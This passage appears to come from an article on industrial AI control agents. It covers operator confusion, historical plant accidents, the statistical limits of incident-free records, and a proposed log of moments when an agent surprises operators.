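Operators lost track of their plants long before AI agents were introduced. In the 2024 design paper, Amazu and colleagues cite two accidents from 2005. At the Buncefield fuel depot in England, overlapping displays hid critical alarms, and the tank-filling procedures lacked detail. At BP's refinery in Texas City, investigators found outdated procedures, false alarms and misleading indications. An agent might have detected some of these problems, or it might have repeated the false readings and made them seem more certain.

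Two cases described earlier are more relevant here. The furnace fire reported by The Chemical Engineer shows how people can accept an AI's wrong advice and apply it to the equipment, though it does not establish why they accepted it. The expert systems on Rathwell's urea reactor confused operators in the same way he now warns about, but those systems followed rules that an engineer could read.

Ordinary plant records may not reveal such confusion. Control systems log operators' manual interventions, but according to Amazu and colleagues, companies rarely analyse them. The researchers found it difficult to extract anything meaningful about behaviour from one gas company's data because of how the company had recorded events. An operator who spends ten minutes working out why the distillate flow has fallen, and then finds that the agent raised the reflux, may leave no trace. If the drum had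 overflowed, an investigator might well have attributed it to operator error.

Even a complete record without incidents would prove little while few agents control plants. Suppose that ten closed-loop agents had each run for a year, and that nobody had seen one confuse an operator badly enough to cause an incident. If incidents occur independently at a constant rate, the 95% upper bound on that rate is

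$$\frac{-\ln 0.05}{10} \approx 0.3 \text{ per agent per year}$$

The clean record would still be compatible with about one incident every three years at each plant. Lowering that bound to one incident every hundred years would take about 300 agent-years without an incident, and the agents would have to stay much the same throughout.

Engineers can find out what operators misunderstand about an agent before an accident happens by recording the times it surprises them. An operator could press a button whenever the agent does something unexpected, and the log would store the readings, the agent's action and the reason it gave. Someone could then ask the operator what they had thought was happening. A month of these entries would show engineers which of the agent's actions operators misunderstand.
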